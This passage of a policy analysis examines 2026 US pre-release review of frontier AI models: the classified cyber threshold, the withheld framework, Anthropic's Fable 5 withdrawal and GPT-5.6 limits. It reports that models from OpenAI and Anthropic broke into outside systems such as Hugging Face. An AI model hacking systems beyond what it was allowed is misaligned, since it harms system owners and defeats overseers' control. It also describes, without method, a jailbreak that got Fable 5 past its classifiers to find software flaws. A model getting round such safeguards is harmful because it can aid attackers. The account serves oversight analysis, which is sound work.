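The company first has to work out whether its model might be covered. Since the threshold is classified, it may have to ask, but the order names no office to approach and sets no deadline for an answer. The 30-day limit on the government's access to covered models doesn't include the time it spends deciding whether a model is covered, so a slow decision could upset the company's schedule. If the decision takes three weeks and the government then wants its full 30 days, the bank and the hospitals get the model about three weeks late.

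The company may also think the NSA director has made a mistake, but the order provides no appeal, and Section 5 creates no right that anyone could enforce in court. Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that developers without security clearances may never even learn how their own models scored.

If the company accepts the decision, it has to arrange access. The order requires protections for trade secrets and against theft by insiders. It doesn't specify whether the government gets a copy of the model or only uses it on the company's servers, or whether testers get a version with reduced safeguards. Keeping a copy on government servers creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that attackers could target the sensitive information that builds up in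 federal systems.

The 30 days end when the company plans to release the model to its trusted partners, in this case on 1 April, though many press reports describe them as ending at the public release. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a company that offered four days would comply. The order also does not address what happens if a company retrains its model on day 20, after the testers have done most of their work.

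If the testers believe on day 30 that a model could break into hospital networks, but the company believes its filters are good enough, the order gives nobody the power to extend the review or settle the disagreement. Before the postponement, *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the draft deferred the question of what to do about a model that failed its vetting. The signed version defers it too. According to the Brennan Center, the company could apparently go ahead because the process is voluntary, but it would have to consider the legal and financial consequences of defying the government. The export-control action against Anthropic made the threat of such consequences credible.

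It is also unclear how trusted partners, such as a bank or a hospital group, will be chosen. The company and the government "collaborate" on the selection, but the order sets no criteria and gives neither side a veto. According to the Federation of American Scientists' memo, CISA had this problem with an earlier industry partnership, whose first members were mostly large cloud and security companies. CISA's advisers told it to make the membership rules clearer. Early access to a powerful model is worth money, so vague rules tend to favour companies that already know the officials involved.

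The order has almost no further provisions for the model after 1 April. It does not set a minimum time between the partners' access and the public release, or require anyone to announce that the model was covered.

### The framework that companies saw in August

The framework could have filled many of these gaps. A White House official said on Monday 3 August that the administration had met the deadline two days earlier, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and officials were due to go through the final version with staff from these and other companies on 4 August. Semafor reported that the same companies had not yet seen the final version's details. Both reports could be true if the draft had changed after the companies commented.

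*White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among those at the meeting on 4 August. People who knew what officials had told the companies described parts of the framework to reporters. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account.

| Subject | Text of the order | Reported content of the framework or briefing |
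|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold | Closed, "state-of-the-art" and a national security risk, with no clear definition of the last two |
| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Version to submit | Models "under development" | As close to public release as possible |
| Security during the review | Protections required, without details | High-security storage, access logs and limits on employees' access |
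| Reviewers | Three lead agencies | Officials from several offices |
| Trusted partners | Chosen jointly | Criteria unclear |
| Disagreement on day 30 | No provision | Nothing reported |

Asking for a nearly finished model makes sense because testers then measure something close to what the public will get. But if they find a serious problem, the company has little time to fix it and has probably already scheduled the launch.

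The exclusion of open-weight models is harder to defend. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported it, citing three sources, and noted that such models were less capable than the best American ones. That was true, but UK AISI put the gap in cyber capabilities at only four to seven months. If the gap holds, open models will pass any fixed threshold within about half a year of the first closed one. Nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so reviewing it afterward would achieve little, and a review before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. Chinese developers would be unlikely to volunteer for review, so the exemption mainly affects American companies that publish their models' weights.

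The White House decided not to publish the framework, although the order classifies only the benchmarking process and with it the threshold. The official who spoke to Axios said that just because things were unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, called the decision "baffling".

Developers that officials hadn't invited could not find out what the voluntary framework involved. In September, a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, and signed by more than 25 organisations from the left and right, asked the White House to publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, summarises their argument that secrecy strengthens the largest developers while others work without knowing what the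 framework says. It was also unclear whether any allied governments could qualify as trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

### The information lawsuit

The Protect Democracy Project requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group wanted to know what the framework contained, which companies took part and what legal authority the government had for it. The group called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime" in its complaint, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

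The government produced 132 pages of records within two weeks. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who received them from the group, said they revealed very little (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides then agreed to narrow the request to four kinds of document, including the text of the framework and the terms on which companies join Gold Eagle. The Next Web describes Gold Eagle as a programme to coordinate AI-powered cyber defence, and it appears to be the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump ordered in Section 2.

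On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, a refusal that The Information reported in early November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter and its index of the withheld documents:

| Records | Pages | Dates (2026) | Main grounds for withholding |
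|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; a cybersecurity information law; internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners had clearance | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the same cybersecurity law; confidential business information |

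The national-security exemption applies only to properly classified information. In August an official described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or some passages may have been secret from the start. According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and no part of the 60 pages can be separated out and released. That is a strong claim to make about seven pages of voluntary rules that officials had already gone through with companies at a meeting.

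The index shows that officials began clearing trusted partners on or before 25 June, five weeks before they finished the framework, so the review was running before its rules were complete. The government also says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists. If developers' existing customers are the main candidates, a small hospital or water company that has never bought a frontier model could easily miss out, although the order lists rural hospitals and local utilities among its intended beneficiaries.

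The government pointed only to the draft order of 24 May for the framework's legal authority. That draft includes a discussion with the Justice Department's legal advisers. A purely voluntary test needs little legal authority, but the question of authority is more serious if officials can decide which customers receive a product first. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November, and the index contains no record described as Gold Eagle's terms.

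### The NSA or CAISI

The argument over who should test models began before the order. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported signs that the White House, then preparing the May draft, preferred the intelligence agencies to the Commerce Department. Under Biden's 2024 memorandum, the NSA had run classified cyber tests while the civilian institute led the unclassified ones. Under Trump's order, the government uses the classified test to decide which models it asks to see.

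The NSA has good reasons to be involved. Its staff know how foreign states break into networks and which software flaws those states are using, and they can study dangerous results in secure facilities. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to such models. A former official told CyberScoop that agencies had depended on "a lot of hand holding" from the companies but now felt ready to test models themselves.

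Testing models, however, requires different skills from breaking into networks. CAISI's staff had tested models for years, and the centre already had agreements with five large American developers. Nextgov/FCW reported in May that the Business Software Alliance had called CAISI "the right institutional home" for the work.

Commerce officials argued, according to The Next Web, that putting evaluation inside the intelligence community would drive companies away and make foreign governments see safety tests as a weapon. The first prediction has not clearly come true. Three leading developers helped with the draft framework, and Google said in July that it had shown the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The companies may have cooperated because they feared export controls, though, and that fear would not make them candid. On the second prediction, Hickok similarly argues that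 other countries are unlikely to rely on an American intelligence agency's approval in choosing AI systems.

Each body also has a conflict of interest. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so a model that finds unknown flaws is useful to it as well as worrying. CAISI's mandate includes promoting American technology, and it relies on developers' goodwill.

The other two lead agencies, CISA and the Treasury, do little to counterbalance the NSA. The Brennan Center reports that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, and that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead on AI risks beyond banking. The NSA's own leadership was purged in 2025. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order relies on existing budgets and does not make clear which organisations should do the technical work of building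 the benchmarks.

In his letter, Budd asked the administration to let the NSA and CAISI work together, which is the most sensible approach. The NSA could supply realistic attack tasks and secure rooms, while CAISI ran the models and checked the statistics. The two already belonged to the TRAINS taskforce. The order allows this, since the lead agencies can coordinate with others "as appropriate", but doesn't require it.

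The Federation of American Scientists' memo goes further and proposes that one body test the models and another rule on them. It objects that the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch an error. Under the proposal, federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would run the classified tests and report whether a model exceeded the threshold, fell short of it or could not be placed, but the NSA director would still make the decision. The memo suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. It describes the centres as having no stake in the result, which is true of their relations with AI companies but less true of their relations with the defence department, which pays for them and includes the NSA.

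### What a cyber-only threshold leaves out

The order's threshold depends only on "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave expert help with engineering a biological virus would fall below it. The most likely examples are specialised models trained mainly on biological data, for which Biden's revoked order had set a much lower reporting threshold.

The large general-purpose models that lead in cyber often also do well in biology and chemistry, so the threshold will probably cover many of the models that are strong in those fields. Agencies could then use the 30 days to run other tests, but the order does not require them to. Its only benchmark would not cover biological or chemical weapons, both of which are in CAISI's mandate.

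The threshold also measures what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed that its models had broken into outside systems. A cyber capability test could show that a model is able to do this, but not whether it would do it without being asked.

Hickok's longer list of omissions includes privacy, civil liberties and public safety. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as whether a system acts on human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks.

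There is a case for starting with cyber capabilities. Mythos had made the danger immediate, and testers can check objectively whether an attack on a computer works, which is much harder to do safely with a pathogen. A narrow test that agencies can finish in 30 days may be more useful than a broad one they rush.

The unpublished framework may be broader than the order. Axios' sources said that the framework's definition of a covered model refers to national security risks in general, which could include biological weapons. They also said that officials had not clearly defined "covered model", so a company with a strong biology model and an average cyber score would have to ask whether the model is covered.

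## The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Agencies had not yet built the order's classified tests, but CAISI already had agreements with both companies. The two cases are therefore a good check on whether officials use a testing unit's results in high-stakes decisions.

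### Why Mythos alarmed officials

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was too dangerous to release to the public. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Mythos could find unknown flaws in software that experts had examined for decades, then combine them into a complete attack without human help. Anthropic also tested whether its models could turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The test left out some of the browser's protections, so the results overstate the danger to an ordinary user. Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8, the company's best public model before June, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models.

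Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the government's response because he feared attacks on the financial system. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reported that he and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April. At the time, the government was fighting the company in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain label.

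Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations, through a programme called Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. The programme began with 12 American companies and soon added about 40 more. The administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a global telecoms company at the government's request, but the longer list had damaged trust. The Washington Post, as summarised by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released its next model.

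### The withdrawal

That model came out on 9 June in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, for the general public, was the same model with added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When the classifiers flagged a request about hacking, most of Anthropic's products passed it to the weaker Opus 4.8.

| Date (2026) | Event |
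|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive warns Bessent about Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce Department imposes export controls; Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 14–16 June | First talks in Washington end without a deal |
| 25 June | Press reports the White House's request to OpenAI |
| 26 June | Government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations; OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
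| 30 June | Government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |
| 9 July | Date on OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 |

Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic about it. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, then raised it on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they encouraged him to contact Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

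On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down. The formal directive, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

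According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick after realising that the letter would take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The nationality rule was therefore a legal means of withdrawing the models. It would have made little sense as a safeguard in its own right, since it left American criminals free to use them.

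### Export control as a legal basis

Lutnick used the powers of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of his department that controls exports of sensitive technology. Under its "deemed export" standard, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it. His letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s frontier cybersecurity AI models* called this the first known use of export controls to remove AI software, rather than chips or other hardware, from public access.

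Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". It relied on powers that were not designed for public AI services, whose users send text to the company's servers and get text back without receiving the model itself. Bullock also saw a possible conflict with the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The parties negotiated a settlement, so no court ruled on either point.

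The threat also extended to other AI developers. In a client note titled *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality.

### How serious the weakness was

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find flaws in software, a task its classifiers often block. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, described the results as a few minor, already known flaws. The company's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration.

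Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and concluded that the researchers had obtained only the kind of help that defenders need every day. Facebook's former security chief, Alex Stamos, organised an open letter against the controls, and more than 100 security professionals signed it. The Wall Street Journal's Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that many experts who had seen the report considered the government's response an overreaction.

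Officials said the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities but published no evidence. They also complained about the company's attitude. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official said Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

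Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence about what Amazon demonstrated. If a small, cheap model can do the same thing, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. But the comparison can't show whether the bypass also gave access to the full abilities of Mythos 5, which Fable 5 contained. Mythos 5 built working Firefox attacks in 88.4% of attempts, ten times the rate of Opus 4.8. Testers could have looked into this by trying the bypass on tasks that only Mythos-class models can do. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no such capability. The government also ran tests, but it has not published the results.

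Before the release, Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, and the model's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts to build an attack, after an average of 27 turns. That is a strong result for overt attempts to write exploits, but it provides little evidence of how the safeguards handle requests that look like routine repair work.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. According to press accounts, officials at first wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible for any current model. By Tuesday the talks had stalled.

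The eventual fix was much narrower. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The 99% figure covers one known method, so it doesn't show how well Fable 5 would resist a new one. Anthropic also promised designated government partners earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

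With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its proposal has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to use;
- how easily others could find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score very low on the first. The proposal comes from companies with products to sell, but an agreed scale would have helped in June, when the two sides argued over the word "serious" without a shared definition.

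### The limits on GPT-5.6

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office made the request to OpenAI. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Quartz (2026) reported that the government wanted to test the security of new models before a wider release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer".

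OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary but publicly objected to it. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users.

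OpenAI's agreement was voluntary in the sense that the company received no order. But it had just seen the government take Anthropic's best product off the market in one evening. The think tank CEPA argues that the controls on Anthropic "turned voluntary review into required oversight", and OpenAI's quick agreement fits that view.

The government's reasons for including GPT-5.6 are also unclear. On the weekend after the Anthropic order, an administration official told Axios that other models had not reached Mythos's level, and that any that did would have to go through the administration. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that its two stronger versions could find flaws and build parts of an attack, but could not carry out a complete attack on well-defended targets by themselves. No official explained publicly whether GPT-5.6 had reached Mythos's level or the government had lowered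 its threshold.

The restriction ended without a public finding. The system card is dated 9 July, and Gold reported in August that both companies had since released their models widely. The limited preview lasted about two weeks if the card's date marks the general launch. Fable 5 was offline for nearly three weeks.

### What CAISI tested and who decided

Anthropic tested Fable's safeguards with the US government, UK AISI and private firms for thousands of hours in total in the weeks before launch. Its statement doesn't name the American agencies or give their share of those hours. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI "seems to have tested the model itself" days before it went offline, and that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. Fable 5 went offline only three days after its release, so CAISI could have tested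 it before or after the release.

It is also unclear what the government told Anthropic before the launch. The company says it received explicit approval to release Fable 5. A source close to the company told Axios only that the government had advance notice and did not object. Either way, the government could have raised its concerns before the launch.

Lutnick sent the directive on Trump's instructions. Transformer, citing Politico, lists the officials who weighed in: Lutnick, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, the head of the export-control bureau, and three White House aides. Fall is not among them, and he reportedly held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations "seem to have had little influence over what actually happened".

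For the withdrawal, that conclusion is probably right. The decision came about a day after Jassy's call, and none of the accounts gives a CAISI finding as a reason. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once the issue clearly needed attention, but did not say whether it had results before Lutnick sent the letter. Officials would have had good reason to mention a CAISI finding that the safeguards were weak, since it would have been their best evidence, and any earlier finding that the safeguards were strong did not stop the order.

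CAISI had more influence on the restoration. According to the same official, Anthropic arrived in Washington with changes it considered nearly sufficient. CAISI and the NSA said the changes were not good enough, and the company made further fixes before agency heads approved the release. This account comes from one unnamed official, who had an interest in making the process look technical, but it is specific, and Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the new safeguards.

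The two accounts are harder to reconcile on what CAISI thought. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", yet CAISI rejected the first fixes. Perhaps it thought the safeguards were strong overall but still had one gap to close. In that case, its findings would have supported a repair much more than a recall. CAISI has published no assessment of its own, so its opinion is public only through Anthropic, which wanted its product back, and an official defending the government's decision.

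Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles also pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, so technical results were not the only influence on the decision. CAISI appears to have had an even smaller role in OpenAI's case. Two White House offices made the request, and Transformer describes CAISI as only peripherally involved in delaying and then approving GPT-5.6.

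### Credits in the system cards

A system card is the report on capabilities and safety that a developer publishes with a model. The companies' cards are a rough public record of which government units contributed findings. The table lists the section headings in these cards that name a government tester.

| Card | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Cyber capabilities | Cyber capabilities |
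| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9 June) | Cyber capabilities, safeguards, alignment, monitorability | None |
| GPT-5.6 (9 July) | Safeguards, alignment, monitorability | None |

"Alignment" here means whether the model behaves as its developers intend, and "monitorability" means how well people can follow its reasoning. Transformer found that the two later cards list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI.

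Anthropic's card gives the British findings in enough detail for a minister to act on. UK AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 and found its hacking skills similar to those of Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 completed the simulated corporate attack "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It got as far as step 21 of 23 on a harder network with basic defences, and it failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly protected company networks once it was inside them.

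Transformer takes the missing credits as a sign that the British unit has been better at this work. The British unit has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, which may be part of the explanation. But OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had a section on CAISI's cyber tests only a few months earlier, so CAISI could do work that a developer could publish. The credits disappeared at about the time officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments. That instruction may also have covered results in companies' documents, though no account confirms it. Classification could also explain the gap. In any case, a missing credit is poor evidence that CAISI did no testing, since Anthropic says CAISI tested Fable's safeguards and Fable's card has no section on that work.

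### Acting first

There is a reasonable case for what the government did on 12 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, and at least one outside company knew a way past some of its safeguards. If the bypass had been as bad as officials feared, attackers could have used it while the government spent a week testing. An order can also be reversed, as this one was, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a bank. The company that assured officials the problem was minor also had a lot of money at stake.

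Officials may also have had information they could not publish. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the controls were partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos. An intelligence agency might well be unable to explain the basis for such suspicions. They would also explain why the rule was based on nationality, which is otherwise an odd response to a jailbreak.

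But this reason differed from the one officials gave in public. A tester can check whether a bypass exposes dangerous skills, but not whether a customer has ties to Beijing or a chief executive has the right attitude. The letter did not specify the security concern, so the government never had to commit to one of these explanations. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass and had to work out for itself which report had prompted the order, which would have made a quick fix difficult.

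Administration officials also claimed that Anthropic had failed to "honor" Trump's new executive order. But Anthropic had no procedure to follow, because agencies still had seven weeks to design the order's voluntary review. The Brennan Center pointed out that the Commerce Department acted before the classified testing process could have been in place.

Urgency may justify an unexplained order on a Friday evening, but that argument also weakens with time, and the controls lasted 18 days. Within the first few days, the Commerce Department could have told Anthropic in writing what the fault was and what result would satisfy CAISI and the NSA, while keeping any intelligence about China in a classified annex. Other developers needed that information too. OpenAI was negotiating over GPT-5.6 in the same weeks and, according to one of Axios' sources, did not know what was being discussed in the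 talks with Anthropic, so it could not learn from them which safeguards the government would accept.

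## The US centre under White House direction, autumn 2026

Chris Fall, who led CAISI during the disputes over Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, resigned in July 2026 after three months as director. Collins (2026) reports in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that neither Fall nor the government gave a reason. Fall was the third senior official working on AI oversight to leave that year, after David Sacks in March and Collin Burns in April.

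Arvind Raman took over CAISI (Mullick, 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief*). He also heads NIST, and in November he was still only CAISI's acting director. ABC News mentions other departures from the centre but gives no numbers or names.

An acting director can sign agreements and approve reports, and CAISI published its Kimi K3 assessment two days after news of the resignation. But an acting director who also runs an agency of several thousand people has little time to argue over a test result, and is usually less able than a permanent one to refuse an instruction from the White House.

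### A new name and a task force

On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law permits. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that the order kept the existing legal definition of AI for the time being. It also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose an updated definition to Congress. A new definition could change which systems federal laws on AI cover.

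NIST adapted quickly. Its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), is marked as last updated on 30 September. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in three years. Lutnick had issued a new mission along with the 2025 name, but no account of the 2026 change mentions new tasks.

In early October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal AI policy and the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and operators of critical infrastructure. It reports to him and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, who runs research at the defence department; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

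None of them comes from the Commerce Department. In the spring, Commerce officials objected to a proposal for a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Trump's announcement put the Director in charge of coordinating the government's work on AI but did not create the centre.

### Who CAISI's officials answer to

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises the story, in which a senior Commerce official also said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage CAISI.

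That would have been around April. If the date is right, Kratsios and Cairncross were already helping to run CAISI in May, when the White House reportedly had the notice about testing agreements deleted, and in June, when Cairncross was reportedly one of the officials who told the centre to pause its assessments. Press accounts at the time described the White House as overruling a Commerce Department unit, but on this account the minister responsible for the unit had invited the White House to help run it.

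Lutnick did not need a new law for this, because the Commerce Department had created the centre by announcement and no statute specified who had to manage it.

The Associated Press reported on 8 November, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI officials "recently were asked to informally report to an office of the White House". It did not name the office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISI but pointed to its new task force.

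| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fall resigned and the head of NIST is acting director | Open press reports |
| The centre has a new name | NIST's own documents |
| Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force | His announcement |
| Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI | One senior Commerce official, unnamed |
| Three senior officials are to move to the White House | One White House official, unnamed |
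| CAISI officials were asked to report informally to a White House office | Two former government officials, unnamed |
| White House officials changed a test result | No account gives an example |

The Information and the Associated Press may be describing the same arrangement. The Information's sources were administration officials, one of whom defended the plan, so the evidence for White House control is stronger than it would be from the two former officials alone. The claim that the arrangement is informal rests only on those former officials. If there is no written reporting line, a congressional committee would struggle to establish who saw a draft report and who asked for changes.

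The story also calls CAISI "an independent division" of the Commerce Department. That overstates how independent the centre was before the change, since it was part of NIST and a minister could rewrite its mission with a press statement.

### Political pressure or more influence

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions on subjects like bioweapons, and that officials might soften findings to please the technology industry. Events earlier in the year give these concerns some support. Lobbying by technology executives helped postpone the May executive order, and a call from Amazon's chief executive preceded the withdrawal of Fable 5. White House officials who take such calls would now also supervise the people testing those companies' models.

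Pressure could also make a report harsher. The White House reportedly removed Burns because he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the government. A company in such a dispute might reasonably worry that officials would describe its model's weaknesses more severely than a rival's.

CAISI's published results offer some reassurance. In July, about three months after Kratsios and Cairncross reportedly became its co-managers, CAISI published GLM-5.2's good results against hijacking, even though they did not suit the administration's warnings about Chinese AI. But CAISI has published no full report on an American model since then, so outsiders can't check whether it would be equally frank about one. The reported interference so far has concerned whether CAISI may publish, which officials can control without changing any scores.

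Others told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House official who spoke to The Information said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

The Fable 5 case supports this argument. Cabinet and White House officials decided to withdraw the model, and Fall was reportedly not among them. A CAISI scientist involved in the decision could have asked whether cheaper models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Anthropic later reported that eight other models could, but by then Fable 5 was offline.

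There is little sign yet that CAISI has gained this kind of influence. Trump asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, not CAISI, for a report on AI risks. According to 张 in *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, CNBC noticed in July that officials had not named CAISI among the agencies in Gold Eagle, the cyber-defence programme. The accounts do not report any increase in the centre's $10 million annual budget, and only Congress can appropriate more.

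Moving three senior people also strains a small unit. They may give better advice in the White House, but they will have less time to supervise tests, and the quality of their advice depends on the quality of the measurements behind it.

On balance, the evidence for the critics' reading is stronger, because the White House has reportedly already used its control to stop publication. Both readings could be true, since CAISI's staff could have the president's attention but no longer be free to tell anyone else what they found.

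### What a car-safety regulator can do

The Associated Press's comparison with car safety refers to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The law behind NHTSA's crash tests is the most useful part of the comparison.

American carmakers also police themselves to some extent, because they certify their own vehicles and don't need NHTSA's approval before they sell a new model. But the public standards they certify against are binding, and they must report safety defects. NHTSA can buy a car from a dealer and crash-test it without asking the manufacturer. It can order a recall if it finds a defect, and companies that break the rules face fines.

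CAISI could pay for access to a public AI model in much the same way. But without the developer's help, it could not switch off the model's external filters or see the model before release. It also has no power to order a repair.

Before NHTSA orders a recall, it must also tell the manufacturer what it has found and give it a chance to respond. In June, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic an afternoon's notice and did not specify the security concern in its letter. Because the government had no recall power designed for AI, it used export controls, which let it act quickly but did not require it to find that the product was unsafe.

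A statute could make White House instructions to CAISI easier for the public to notice, though it would not take the centre out of politics. NHTSA is part of the Transportation Department, and the president nominates its head. But federal law requires carmakers to show the agency's crash ratings on the window stickers of new cars, so if the White House told NHTSA to stop publishing ratings, buyers would see that they were missing. When CAISI reportedly received such an instruction, the public learned of it only because someone spoke to a newspaper.

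### The White House Accord

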